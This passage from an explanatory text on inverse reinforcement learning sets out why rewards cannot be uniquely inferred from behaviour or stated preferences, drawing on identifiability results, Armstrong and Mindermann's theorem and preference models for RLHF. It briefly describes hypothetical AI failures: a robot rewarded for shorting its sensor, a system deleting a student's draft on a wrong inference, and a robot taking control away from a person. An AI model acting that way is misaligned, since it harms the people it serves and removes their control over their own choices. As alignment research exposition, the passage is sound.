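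The commuter's record shows how this can go wrong. With both weights at zero, she would choose at random, and her trips would average 32.5 minutes and $9. Her real trips were shorter and more expensive, so the computer lowers the weight on minutes and raises the weight on dollars, ending at about −0.045 per minute and +0.022 per dollar. These weights predict taxis on exactly 80 per cent of mornings, but they imply that she enjoys spending money. If the engineer forbids a positive weight on dollars, the result implies that she doesn't care about money at all. Weights of −1 and −1.97 fit just as well, and so do −0.1 and −0.093, but the first pair makes a dollar worth about two minutes to her and the second makes it worth less than one. Ten thousand more mornings with the same two options would not show which weights are right.

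### Why a perfect expert leaves the reward open

Suppose the commuter never makes a mistake and we know her entire policy. The simplest reward function that explains it is zero everywhere. If every step earns zero reward, every policy is optimal, including hers. Zero therefore belongs to every feasible reward set, however much behaviour we observe. Amin and Singh point out that a person who wants nothing might do anything, including exactly what the commuter does, so no algorithm could reliably recognise such a person without misjudging others.

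Under the Boltzmann rule, a zero reward would make her choices random, so her record rules it out. But we can set the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that she takes it, here −0.22 for a taxi and −1.61 for a bus. Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator. It fits her behaviour perfectly, but only by rewarding whatever she already does, so we learn no more than we would from cloning her behaviour.

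A less obvious ambiguity comes from *potential shaping*. Take any function h that gives each state a number, called its potential, and change the reward as follows:

new reward = old reward + γ · E[h(next state)] − h(state).

E stands for the expected value over the possible next states, and γ is the discount factor, which Rawat and Rust write as β. The change doesn't affect any choice, because the added terms cancel. A step gains reward for leading to a state with a high potential, but the next step loses the same amount, after discounting, for starting there. The total for every course of action from the same starting point therefore shifts by the same amount, −h(start).

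For example, suppose the commuter can take the bus from home to the office, with a reward of 0, or walk to a park, with a reward of −1. All later rewards are 0. The discount factor is 0.9, and we set h to 10 for the park and 0 everywhere else.

| | True reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the bus from home | 0 | 0 |
| Walking from home | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 |
| The step at the park | 0 | −10 |
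| Return from the bus | 0 | 0 |
| Return from walking, park open | −1 | 8 + 0.9 × (−10) = −1 |
| Return from walking, park closed | −1 | 8 |

The two functions describe very different preferences. Under the true one, she slightly dislikes walking and doesn't mind the park, while under the altered one, she loves walking and can't stand the park. But as long as the park is open, the bus scores higher under both, 0 to −1, so nobody could tell the functions apart by watching her.

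Then the city closes the park, and walking now leads to the office. Under the true reward, she still takes the bus. A system with the altered reward has her walk, because walking still scores 8 and the step that used to cancel it no longer follows.

The system fails because it stored 8 as the reward for walking, although that total included 9 points for arriving at the park. If it had attached the 9 points to the arrival, they would have disappeared with the park, and walking would have scored −1 again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that shaping attached to transitions in this way never changes the optimal policy. They also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, no other addition is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this second result to cases where one has certain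 kinds of knowledge about the transitions.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how far observing a Boltzmann expert in a single environment narrows down her reward function. For any values we assign to the states, exactly one reward function has those values and produces the observed policy. With ten states and three actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find, but the policy gives only 20 independent numbers because the three probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves one unknown per state. The expert's behaviour shows how she ranks the actions once their consequences are included, but it doesn't separate what she likes about an action from what she likes about where it leads.

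Bayes' rule, which worked for the commuter who paid in euros, can't help when two candidate reward functions predict the same behaviour. No observation changes their relative odds, so the choice between them depends only on the researcher's initial guess.

### What a change of environment can settle

If we watched the commuter on one morning after the park closed, we would see her take the bus, which would refute the altered reward. Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity *experimental unidentifiability*, where two reward functions both explain the behaviour in the environments observed so far but would lead to different behaviour in another. *Representational unidentifiability* is the ambiguity that remains after every possible experiment. It includes the choice of units and of the zero point, which make no difference to behaviour in any environment, and the zero reward, which no behaviour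 can refute.

Their example is an animal in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may want only x, or it may also find a square y rewarding and pass through it whenever that adds no steps. Its behavior in a second maze shows that y is rewarding too. In a third, x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four, and the animal goes to y, which gives an idea of how the two rewards compare.

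An experimenter who could rearrange the world at will could learn a person's rewards from few experiments. Amin and Singh first find the best and worst states with a knockout tournament, in which the subject chooses between staying in one state and moving to another. They then use a standard gamble to place each remaining state on the scale between these two, with the subject acting instead of answering questions. One experiment can test many states at once, so about 20 experiments would be enough to measure the rewards of 100 states to within 1 per cent of the range.

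Amin and Singh consider such power over the environment unrealistic, so they also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid. One square was worth 10 to the simulated subject, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. The best standard method, working from a single maze, still misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5 points.

Cao and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann expert's behavior determines the reward up to a constant if the expert acts on the same reward in two sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors. One can't ask the commuter to become more patient for a month without changing anything else she wants, and using a second, more patient person would assume that both want the same things. Strikes and fare rises put her in new environments, though these may not differ enough. Rawat and Rust cite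 work showing that with limited data, the error in the inferred reward depends on how strongly the environments differ, even when they satisfy the formal condition for a unique answer.

Another approach separates the shaping from the reward during learning. Rawat and Rust describe a method by Justin Fu and colleagues that fits one function for the reward and another for the potential. Fu's team trained a simulated four-legged "ant" by imitation, and it failed completely when they disabled two of its legs. With the separately learned reward, the ant could be retrained to crawl. The method's guarantee holds only if an action taken in a given state always has the same outcome and rewards depend only on the state. The commuter's −1 is for the act of walking, so the guarantee would not cover her.

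How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the reward function is for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) develops this point into a way of comparing data sources. An app can use the altered reward without harm to book trips while the park is open, but not to plan around closures. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh let the system act for a person through a series of tasks. Whenever it surprises her by doing worse than she would have done, she demonstrates what she wanted. They aim to limit the number of surprises, which is a more modest goal than finding her reward function, and she still has to put up with the surprises that occur.

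### The same problem in economics

Economists began inferring rewards from sequences of choices well before computer scientists did, under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. They usually assume that a person always picks the best option but knows things that the observer doesn't. The commuter, for instance, may have had a book to finish on the two mornings she took the bus. If these hidden influences follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, her choices look to the observer exactly as if she were following the Boltzmann rule.

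Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that this model and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning are the same. With matching scales, the same rewards and discount factor lead to the same policy, so no record of states and actions can show which explanation is true. The difference matters for the commuter because the app should find out her reasons for taking the bus if she had any, but there may be nothing to find out if she was choosing partly at random.

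Economists mostly want the reward function to predict what people will do under new conditions. Denmark has long had some of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and because the taxes hardly varied, past behaviour contains little direct evidence of what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe a study, co-authored by Rust, that inferred consumers' preferences from how they bought and traded cars under the existing taxes, then simulated alternatives. In the simulations, combining lower taxes on new cars with a higher petrol tax made most Danes better off, raised more revenue from cars, and reduced carbon dioxide emissions.

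To get a unique reward function, economists often assume they already know the reward for one action in every state. A recent model of people who read serial fiction, for example, sets the reward for giving up the story at zero. With one reward per state fixed, the number of unknowns equals the number of independent observations, so the remaining rewards can be calculated. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model can fit every observed choice perfectly with the wrong rewards, and its predictions for new conditions may fail.

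In field experiments that Rawat and Rust cite, models fitted only to a control group accurately predicted how the treatment group would change its behaviour. This is good evidence for the models' predictions about those changes, but weaker evidence that the models correctly describe what people want, because some predictions are the same for every reward function in the feasible set.

### Demonstrators who are not optimal

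Most of these methods assume that the expert acts optimally, or nearly so, apart from random variation. Two papers from May 2026 relax this assumption and measure a demonstrator's shortcomings by *regret*, the value lost by not acting optimally.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) starts with several imperfect demonstrators and a declared upper limit on each one's regret. The method keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. The commuter on two different days can serve as two demonstrators. Suppose she pays $12 extra for a taxi that saves 25 minutes, but takes the bus on a day when the taxi costs $30 extra. If both choices were optimal, a dollar is worth between 0.83 and 2.08 minutes to her. If each choice could have fallen short of the best option by up to five minutes' worth of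 value, the range widens to between 0.67 and 2.5 minutes.

More demonstrations can only shrink the set of feasible reward functions. Kim and colleagues also prove that this set can come close to the feasible set of a perfect expert, even when no demonstrator is nearly optimal. A poor demonstrator's behaviour rules out any reward function under which it would be further from optimal than the declared limit. The demonstrators must cover enough different behaviour, and some of the declared limits must be nearly exact. Experiments in a grid world and with language models agreed with the theory.

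But someone has to set the limits. If a dollar were worth three minutes to the commuter, taking the $12 taxi would have left her worse off by the equivalent of 11 minutes, and a limit of five minutes would permanently exclude her true reward function. To set the limit correctly, one would have to know how far her behaviour falls short of her wants, and her wants are what the method is supposed to find. People's errors also tend to be systematic, so one can't assume that they average out.

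*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) considers someone who is still discovering what she likes, such as a viewer who tries many genres before settling on thrillers. An observer sees what she watches but not how much she enjoys it. The paper first assumes only that her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can then learn which option is best for her by predicting that her latest choice is her favourite. The total loss from these predictions is at most slightly more than her total regret.

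The observer can't count on learning how much she likes everything else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any prediction method, there is a learner of this kind for whom the errors in the estimated rewards never shrink to zero. Once she watches only thrillers, her choices look the same whether comedies are a close second or something she hates. A recommendation system would need to know the difference when no thriller is available.

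The observer learns more if she settles into the Boltzmann rule instead. She then still chooses comedies now and then, more often the more she likes them. The observer can work out the sizes of her rewards from how often she picks each genre, provided the observer knows how consistently she chooses and fixes the zero point of the scale. A viewer who always ends up with her favourite therefore reveals less about her reward function than one who sometimes chooses things she likes less.

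## Can a person's wants be told apart from their mistakes?

Every lunchtime, a canteen offers a woman a slice of cake or a salad, and she takes the cake. She may prefer it, or she may want to eat healthily and give in to temptation every time. An app that orders her lunch should choose cake in the first case and salad in the second, but the record of her lunches is the same in both. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value.

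The inference methods described so far make assumptions about people's mistakes. The Boltzmann rule assumes that mistakes are random, and the methods based on regret assume a limit on their size. Without some such assumption, we cannot tell wants from mistakes by behaviour alone.

### A planner and a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide the source of a person's behaviour into two parts. The reward function R represents what she wants. The *planner* p is the process that turns her wants into behaviour, with all its biases, false beliefs and lapses. Mathematically, a planner is a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy, so her policy π is

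π = p(R).

Decomposing her behaviour means working back from her policy π to a planner p and a reward function R. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with her behaviour if together they produce exactly π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise, so their argument doesn't depend on a shortage of data.

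They then prove that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. If the woman's planner is "take the cake, no matter what", she may want cake, salad or something unrelated to food, and she will take the cake in every case.

This ambiguity differs from the one that remains with a perfect expert. Closing the park showed whether the commuter liked walking, because the competing reward functions predicted different behaviour afterwards. Moving the woman to another canteen would show nothing new, because her policy already covers every canteen and all compatible pairs predict the same behaviour there.

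Knowing how an agent works inside may not reveal what it wants either. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an informal forerunner of the paper, describes a machine programmed only to press one button until an outsider presses a switch, then a second button until the outsider presses the switch again, and so on. This program fits three readings. The machine may want to press the first button, in which case the switch works like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from a tedious social obligation. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys, so that it always does what it wants.

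### How bad a wrong guess can be

An assistant that doesn't know someone's reward function could try to act cautiously, but Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result that limits how much caution can achieve. The result comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies machines that receive false reward signals. In one example, a household robot receives the maximum reward for standing in the shower because doing so short-circuits its sensor. If any kind of error is possible, the robot can't tell whether the reward for showering or the reward for baking cakes is false. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a person's behaviour is like the robot's signal, since it may distort what she wants in any way at all.

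If Reg(π, R) stands for the regret of a policy π under a reward function R, the result is

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half of the most that any policy could lose.

Suppose the app orders ten lunches. One reward function gives 1 for each cake and 0 for each salad, and the other does the reverse. If the app orders k cakes, its regret is 10 − k if she wants cake and k if she wants salad. The two regrets always add up to 10, so the larger is at least 5, half the worst possible regret of 10. Ordering five of each keeps the larger regret as low as possible. The general proof pairs every reward function with its opposite in the same way.

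The bound describes the worst case and gives no probability for it. An engineer who thinks most people who eat cake like it can have the app order cake, and may usually be right, but that belief did not come from the record of lunches. Everitt and colleagues don't find their result surprising, because it doesn't assume any connection between the signal and the truth.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

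Scientists face a similar problem when they fit a theory to data, since endless theories fit equally well, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference, known as Occam's razor, doesn't exclude "Take the cake, no matter what", even though that sounds contrived.

They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A million sevens in a row have low complexity, and a million random digits have high complexity. They then construct three pairs that are compatible with any policy:

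| Pair | Planner | Reward function | The woman in the canteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Returns her policy whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Takes cake but wants nothing |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Gets 1 for cake, 0 for salad |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Gets −1 for cake, 0 for salad |

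The greedy pair is absurd when applied to her whole life, because it assigns a reward to every train she misses and every word she misspells. If she says after lunch that she should have had the salad, it assigns a reward to saying that too. It looks sensible in the canteen because she may well like cake.

All three pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest compatible pair. Applying that pair's planner to its reward function produces her policy, and a few more instructions turn the policy into any of the pairs in the table. The indifferent pair only requires adding a reward of zero. The greedy pair requires a loop that picks the highest-scoring action and a rule that gives a score of 1 to any action that matches the policy.

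Every compatible pair of planner and reward function also has a mirror image, in which the reward function's sign is reversed and the new planner reverses it back before doing what the old planner did. In symbols, the new planner −p is defined by (−p)(R) = p(−R), so (−p)(−R) = p(R), which is her policy. The mirror image is only slightly more complex than the original pair. Suppose the sensible account is that the woman wants to be healthy but overvalues immediate pleasure. In the mirror image, she wants to ruin her health, but her planner works against that want and she acts exactly as before. An assistant that maximised this reward function would do the worst it could for her.

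Other measures of simplicity don't help much. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because each pair in the table has one trivial half. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not a combination that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in others, since this can divide the complexity in any proportion.

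### What is proved and what is conjectured

The proofs depend on the choice of programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes pages to describe. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore require a "reasonable" language, in which steps such as attaching a zero or reversing a sign add at most a small number of bits, c. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, but what makes a language reasonable in general is an open question.

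Even a small c leaves a gap in the argument. The proofs allow the sensible pair to be the shortest of all, with the pairs in the table slightly longer. Under the usual simplicity prior, every extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a difference of 20 bits would favor the sensible pair by about a million to one. To rule out a sensible pair that is shortest or close to it, Armstrong and Mindermann need it to be considerably longer than the shortest pair. They present this as a conjecture and support it only qualitatively.

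Much of the support concerns how detailed a sensible planner would have to be. In experiments on *anchoring*, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A planner that includes this bias has to specify how strong it is for this person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as a bias also vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagreed about the rational choice between Allais's lotteries, with some changing their minds after hearing an argument. A sensible decomposition therefore contains information about whoever made it. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method of decomposition without finding one.

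One objection to the conjecture is that human behaviour is complex, so even the shortest program that generates it will be long. If the brain really worked by applying a planner to a reward function, that program might contain both, and the pairs in the table would be slightly longer versions of it. The best reply is that a sensible pair also determines how far the person falls short of her wants in every situation. For the pairs in the table, that shortfall is either zero everywhere or the same at every step. Unless a short program can calculate her shortfalls from her behaviour, the sensible pair must be longer than is needed to generate the behaviour alone. Nobody has found such a program, which supports the conjecture without proving it. The objection also assumes that a brain divides neatly into a planner and a reward function, which is doubtful.

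The mirror image is a problem even if the conjecture is false, because it differs from the sensible pair by a few symbols at most, and a difference that small depends on the choice of language.

The same argument could be made about physics. A law under which a fixed list of events happens whatever the initial conditions would be almost as simple as the shortest explanation of the world. Physicists still find useful laws, but they can often create new conditions, under which different laws usually imply different results. The woman's sensible pair and its mirror image imply the same behavior under all conditions and differ only in whether that behavior was what she wanted.

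### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann regard their result as an instance of Hume's principle that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is". They also express it as a formula:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. How strongly her behaviour supports a reward function depends on P(p), the probability of each planner, and this has to come from somewhere other than her behaviour. They call whatever fills the gap a *normative assumption*. One could assume, for example, that she is nearly rational, or that what she says after lunch counts for more than what she does at the counter.

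The parallel with Hume is not exact, because her preference for the salad sounds like a fact about her, not a claim about what anyone ought to do. The parallel works better for the word "mistake". Calling her choice of cake a mistake means judging it by a standard, and we can't tell from her behaviour which standard to use.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot serving an irrational person's wants as well as possible would take control away from that person. They admit that their framework does not yet account for self-determination.

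They don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. For example, hardly anyone thinks that anchoring reveals a genuine wish to pay more after seeing a high number. The theorem applies to human observers too, so their agreement must rest on shared normative assumptions. Engineers could try to give a machine the same assumptions, but that leaves open whether any theory shows which ones to adopt.

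### Modelling known biases

The most direct approach is to build into the planner the biases that psychologists have found. Evans and colleagues did this for *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a reward at delay d by 1 + kd. If k is 1 per day, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so a person prefers the $100. But $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44 and $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23, so she plans to wait for the $110. On the thirtieth day, she will change her mind.

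In their main example, someone looks for lunch in a small town. A "naive" planner heads for the Vegetarian Cafe by the shortest route, which passes a Donut Store, and gives in to the donuts when close to the store. A "sophisticated" planner foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it. The program uses Bayes' rule to estimate, from someone's movements, how probable different combinations of wants, beliefs, discounting and random noise are.

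The program received data on three outings in which the same person ate at the Donut Store twice and once took the long way round to the cafe. It estimated a 0.59 probability that the person preferred the cafe, whereas a model without hyperbolic discounting would infer a preference for donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same outings, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the cafe. This is weak evidence that people make the same inference, because the margin of 7 points either way includes an even split. In another experiment, people who had no background information wrote their own explanations. They mentioned ordinary preferences and false beliefs, such as not knowing that a noodle shop was closed, more often than temptation.

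The program avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because its list includes only planners that pursue their wants in some recognisable way, not indifferent or anti-greedy ones. Leaving those out is a normative assumption, and a reasonable one. Evans and colleagues also used human judgements as their standard of success, and they name finding an alternative as a priority for further work.

A greater danger is that the system's list of biases omits the one the person has. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A system that knew only about hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that the student could write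 it again.

When the observer does know a person's bias, it can even help reveal what the person wants. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of someone near a dangerous hole who must risk falling in to reach either of two rewards. A rational person walks away, whichever reward is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns which one it is.

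### Learning the planner from data

Since nobody has a complete list of human biases, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner by training a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Their simulated demonstrators used six styles of planning, including short-sighted and overconfident ones, each with and without random noise. The demonstrators moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty.

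In one version, the network first learned the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, and the system then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In another version, no rewards were known. The network started out as an imitation of an optimal planner, and the system then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. To score each method, the researchers planned with the rewards it had inferred and measured how much true reward this earned. The averages over all 12 demonstrators were:

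| Method | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% |
| Assume a Boltzmann demonstrator | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn both together, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| Learn both together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. The version without the starting point inferred almost worthless rewards but predicted behaviour better. On grids with new walls, it predicted 72 per cent of the optimal demonstrator's actions, against 64 per cent for the version that started near optimal. An engineer who chose between the two by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that inferred worse rewards.

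When the researchers replaced the neural network with an exact planning algorithm and assumed that the demonstrator was nearly optimal, they earned between 87 and 99 per cent for every noise-free demonstrator, biased or not, which was better than either learned planner. The same method earned only about 9 per cent with some of the noisy demonstrators. The researchers concluded that the network's approximations had reduced performance more than learning the bias had improved it.

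In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) largely removed this weakness by not modelling the planner. Because behaviour alone is insufficient, they trained a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using many examples in which both were known. On Shah and colleagues' grids, it came close to the maximum for every demonstrator. In a simulated robotics task, an arm reached towards the place where an object should go but never picked anything up. The network inferred rewards from these gestures, and a system trained on them scored 0.82, against 0.90 for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitate the demonstrator scored zero or less.

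Some demonstrators reached for a point on the opposite side from the goal. An observer who knew none of the rewards would conclude that they wanted to reach that point. Given enough demonstrations labelled with known rewards, a network can learn that such a demonstrator always aims opposite the goal.

Schwarzer and colleagues took their labels from the simulator, with 1,280 tasks and 10,000 labelled states for each in the main robotics experiments. They prove that the method becomes as accurate as the behaviour allows, assuming that new behaviour comes from the same source as the training examples. To get labels for a person, a researcher can set her a task in a laboratory and treat the task's goal as her reward function. But applying the results to her lunches at the canteen means assuming that she errs in the same way when she chooses for herself, and no record of her lunches could confirm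 that. To label the lunches directly, the researcher would already have to know her reward function, which is what the method is supposed to find.

### How accurate must the model of a person be?

No model of a person's planner will be exactly right, so it matters how much small errors in the model distort the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging and one encouraging result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

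The discouraging result concerns continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, a person could differ from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, and the squared error in the inferred reward could still be more than half of the largest possible. The proof constructs such a person by changing the probabilities of exactly the recorded actions. Real people are unlikely to deviate from a model in such a contrived way.

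The encouraging result excludes such cases. It requires, roughly, that once an action has become less attractive as a reward changes, changing the reward further in the same direction never makes the action more attractive again. Then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · average error in the model,

where this c measures how sharply behaviour responds to the reward. Halving the model's error therefore halves the limit on the reward's error. The condition seems natural, but Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation task that violates it.

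They tested the relationship with ten people playing a moon-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then inferred the landing pad's position using models that ranged from a near-optimal pilot to the imitation itself. The error shrank as the model got closer to the imitation, which is encouraging for anyone who can improve a model of human behaviour. But the pad's position was the only unknown, and the researchers assumed that the data could identify it. Their results don't show how to tell whether a planner is nearly right when nobody knows the goal.

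*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) uses a stricter standard, under which a model's errors are tolerable only if they leave the ranking of all policies correct for every possible reward function. By this standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates a wrong value of β, the number that measures how consistently someone chooses, but no other error. The assumption of optimal behaviour tolerates essentially none. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has a similar result for maximum-entropy models. A small error may be acceptable in practice, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows exactly which departures from a model keep the error within a given threshold.

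If the goal is only to find the best policy, the Boltzmann model works as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other. Suppose the woman takes cake on nine days out of ten. The model then gives cake a reward 2.2 higher than salad's if β is 1, and 4.4 higher if β is 0.5. Cake ranks first in both cases, so if she does prefer cake, the model finds the best policy even with the wrong positive β. But if she wants salad and usually gives in to cake, every positive β leads to the wrong answer, and observing more lunches makes the system more confident in it.

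The Boltzmann rule also does not describe someone with limited ability to reason. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that a perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to know the exact value of every action.

### Regret, programs and partial preferences

Armstrong has looked for simple normative assumptions that resolve much of the ambiguity about what a person wants. One is that people's expressions of regret reveal what they want, where "regret" means the ordinary feeling and not lost value. Suppose someone receives either a sword or an iPhone at random. She says she is happy when she gets the sword and unhappy when she gets the phone. Her behaviour alone could also fit her wanting the phone and lying, or just liking to say these words. If we assume that expressions of regret are truthful, we can conclude that she wants the sword.

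She might still be completely irrational. Perhaps she wants the sword, wants to hide this, and is very bad at lying. But if she repeatedly goes out of her way to get swords, it is simpler to suppose that she is rational than that she is irrational in what she says but rational in what she does. So a preference for simplicity does help once the normative assumption is in place.

The assumption is not always true. People thank relatives for presents they dislike, and the woman in the canteen may complain about the cake only when her doctor is listening. Some people regret whatever they choose. An engineer could add exceptions for such cases, but with enough of them the assumption is no longer simple, and it is again hard to tell a want from a bias.

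We could also try to tell wants from mistakes by looking at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice at a poker table with an excellent hand, facing a very confident Bob. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have calculated from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that she will lose. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But this works only if the parts of the program mean what their names suggest, and the parts of a brain have no such names.

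A normative assumption can be much simpler than the wants it reveals. Armstrong shows this with a program that inspects other programs, looking for one component that scores histories and another that chooses actions by those scores. If it finds both, it returns the scoring component as the reward function, however complex that is. Otherwise it returns zero. The program would return zero for a human brain, so Armstrong wants a version that includes assumptions about how people work.

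Armstrong's research programme on human preferences starts from *partial preferences*, the limited comparisons a person makes in her mental models. The woman might imagine an afternoon after eating cake and one after eating salad, and find the second better. Her many comparisons will often conflict. Armstrong would combine them into one reward function, using her preferences about her own preferences, such as a wish not to crave cake, to help decide how much each comparison should count. Someone would still have to choose how to combine them, and different reasonable methods could give her different reward functions.

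## Why do choices between trajectories not settle the reward?

A researcher could ask the woman in the canteen to compare the afternoon after cake with the afternoon after salad, instead of watching what she eats. *Preference-based reward learning* works this way. A person sees two trajectories, or short pieces of them called *segments*, and says which is better. A program then fits a reward function to many such choices.

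Asking people to choose between trajectories could avoid a basic weakness of demonstrations, which is that the demonstrator has to be good at the task. Leike and colleagues, who raised this objection, assumed that for many tasks it is easier to judge an outcome than to produce it. A passenger who can't drive can still tell a smooth ride from a rough one. But the program also needs information about what she was judging, and her choice doesn't include it.

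### From a choice to a reward function

The program starts with a list of segment pairs and the person's choice for each. It takes some candidate reward function r̂, calculates how probable r̂ makes her choices, and adjusts r̂ to make them more probable. Formally, it minimises the *cross-entropy loss*:

loss(r̂) = −Σ [μ₁ · log P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂ | r̂) + μ₂ · log P(σ₂ ≻ σ₁ | r̂)].

The sum runs over all pairs, σ₁ and σ₂ are the two segments, and P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂ | r̂) is the probability that someone with reward function r̂ would choose σ₁. If she chose σ₁, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If she chose σ₂, the values are swapped, and if she had no preference, both are ½. The loss therefore applies the same logarithmic penalty to each choice as behaviour cloning applies to an expert's action. When the loss stops falling, ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise r̂.

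Suppose she sees the same pair ten times and picks the first segment seven times. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability of picking the first segment is 0.7. Under the Boltzmann rule, the first segment must then score log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, more than the second. The program therefore infers the difference between the two scores from how often she picks each segment.

The formula doesn't include a rule for scoring segments, so somebody has to supply a *preference model*, an assumption about how a person's reward function produces her stated choices.

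### Three ways to score a segment

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) compares three preference models, each of which puts a different score into the Boltzmann rule. Below, V*(s) is the expected return from taking the best actions from state s onward, and Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and the best actions after that.

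- *Partial return* is the sum of the rewards within the segment, Σ r.
- *Regret* is the value lost through poor decisions, Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]. Lower is better.
- *Change in expected return* is Σ r + V*(last state) − V*(first state), which measures how much better or worse things stand after the segment than before it.

Most work on learning from preferences assumes partial return. To see how much this assumption matters, imagine a delivery van on a grid. Each move gives a reward of −1, a coin gives +1, and reaching the goal gives +50. The van starts five moves from the goal, so its highest possible return is 50 − 5 = 45. In segment A, it makes three moves away from the goal and picks up a coin on the last one. In segment B, it makes three moves towards the goal.

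| | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| Value of the last state | 50 − 8 = 42 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Regret | 45 − (−2 + 42) = 5 | 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0 |
| Change in expected return | −5 | 0 |
| Probability of choice, by partial return | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Probability of choice, by regret | 0.007 | 0.993 |

Someone who judges by partial return will usually choose A, and someone who judges by regret almost never will, even though both have the same reward function.

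Now suppose that she judges by regret but the program assumes she judges by partial return, and that r̂ can only count moves, coins and arrivals at the goal. In these counts, the two segments differ only by the coin. To explain why she picks B more than 99 times in 100, the program has to give a coin a reward of −5, which implies that she dislikes money.

In the grid, where every move has a predictable result, change in expected return is regret with the sign reversed. They can differ when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $2 and pays $100 one time in 100, so the buyer loses $1 on average. A segment in which someone buys a ticket has a regret of 1 whether or not the ticket wins. If it wins, the partial return and the change in expected return are both +98. Models based on either of these quantities predict that the person comparing segments will prefer the winning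 segment to one in which nobody buys a ticket, while the regret model predicts the opposite.

### How people choose, and what their choices can identify

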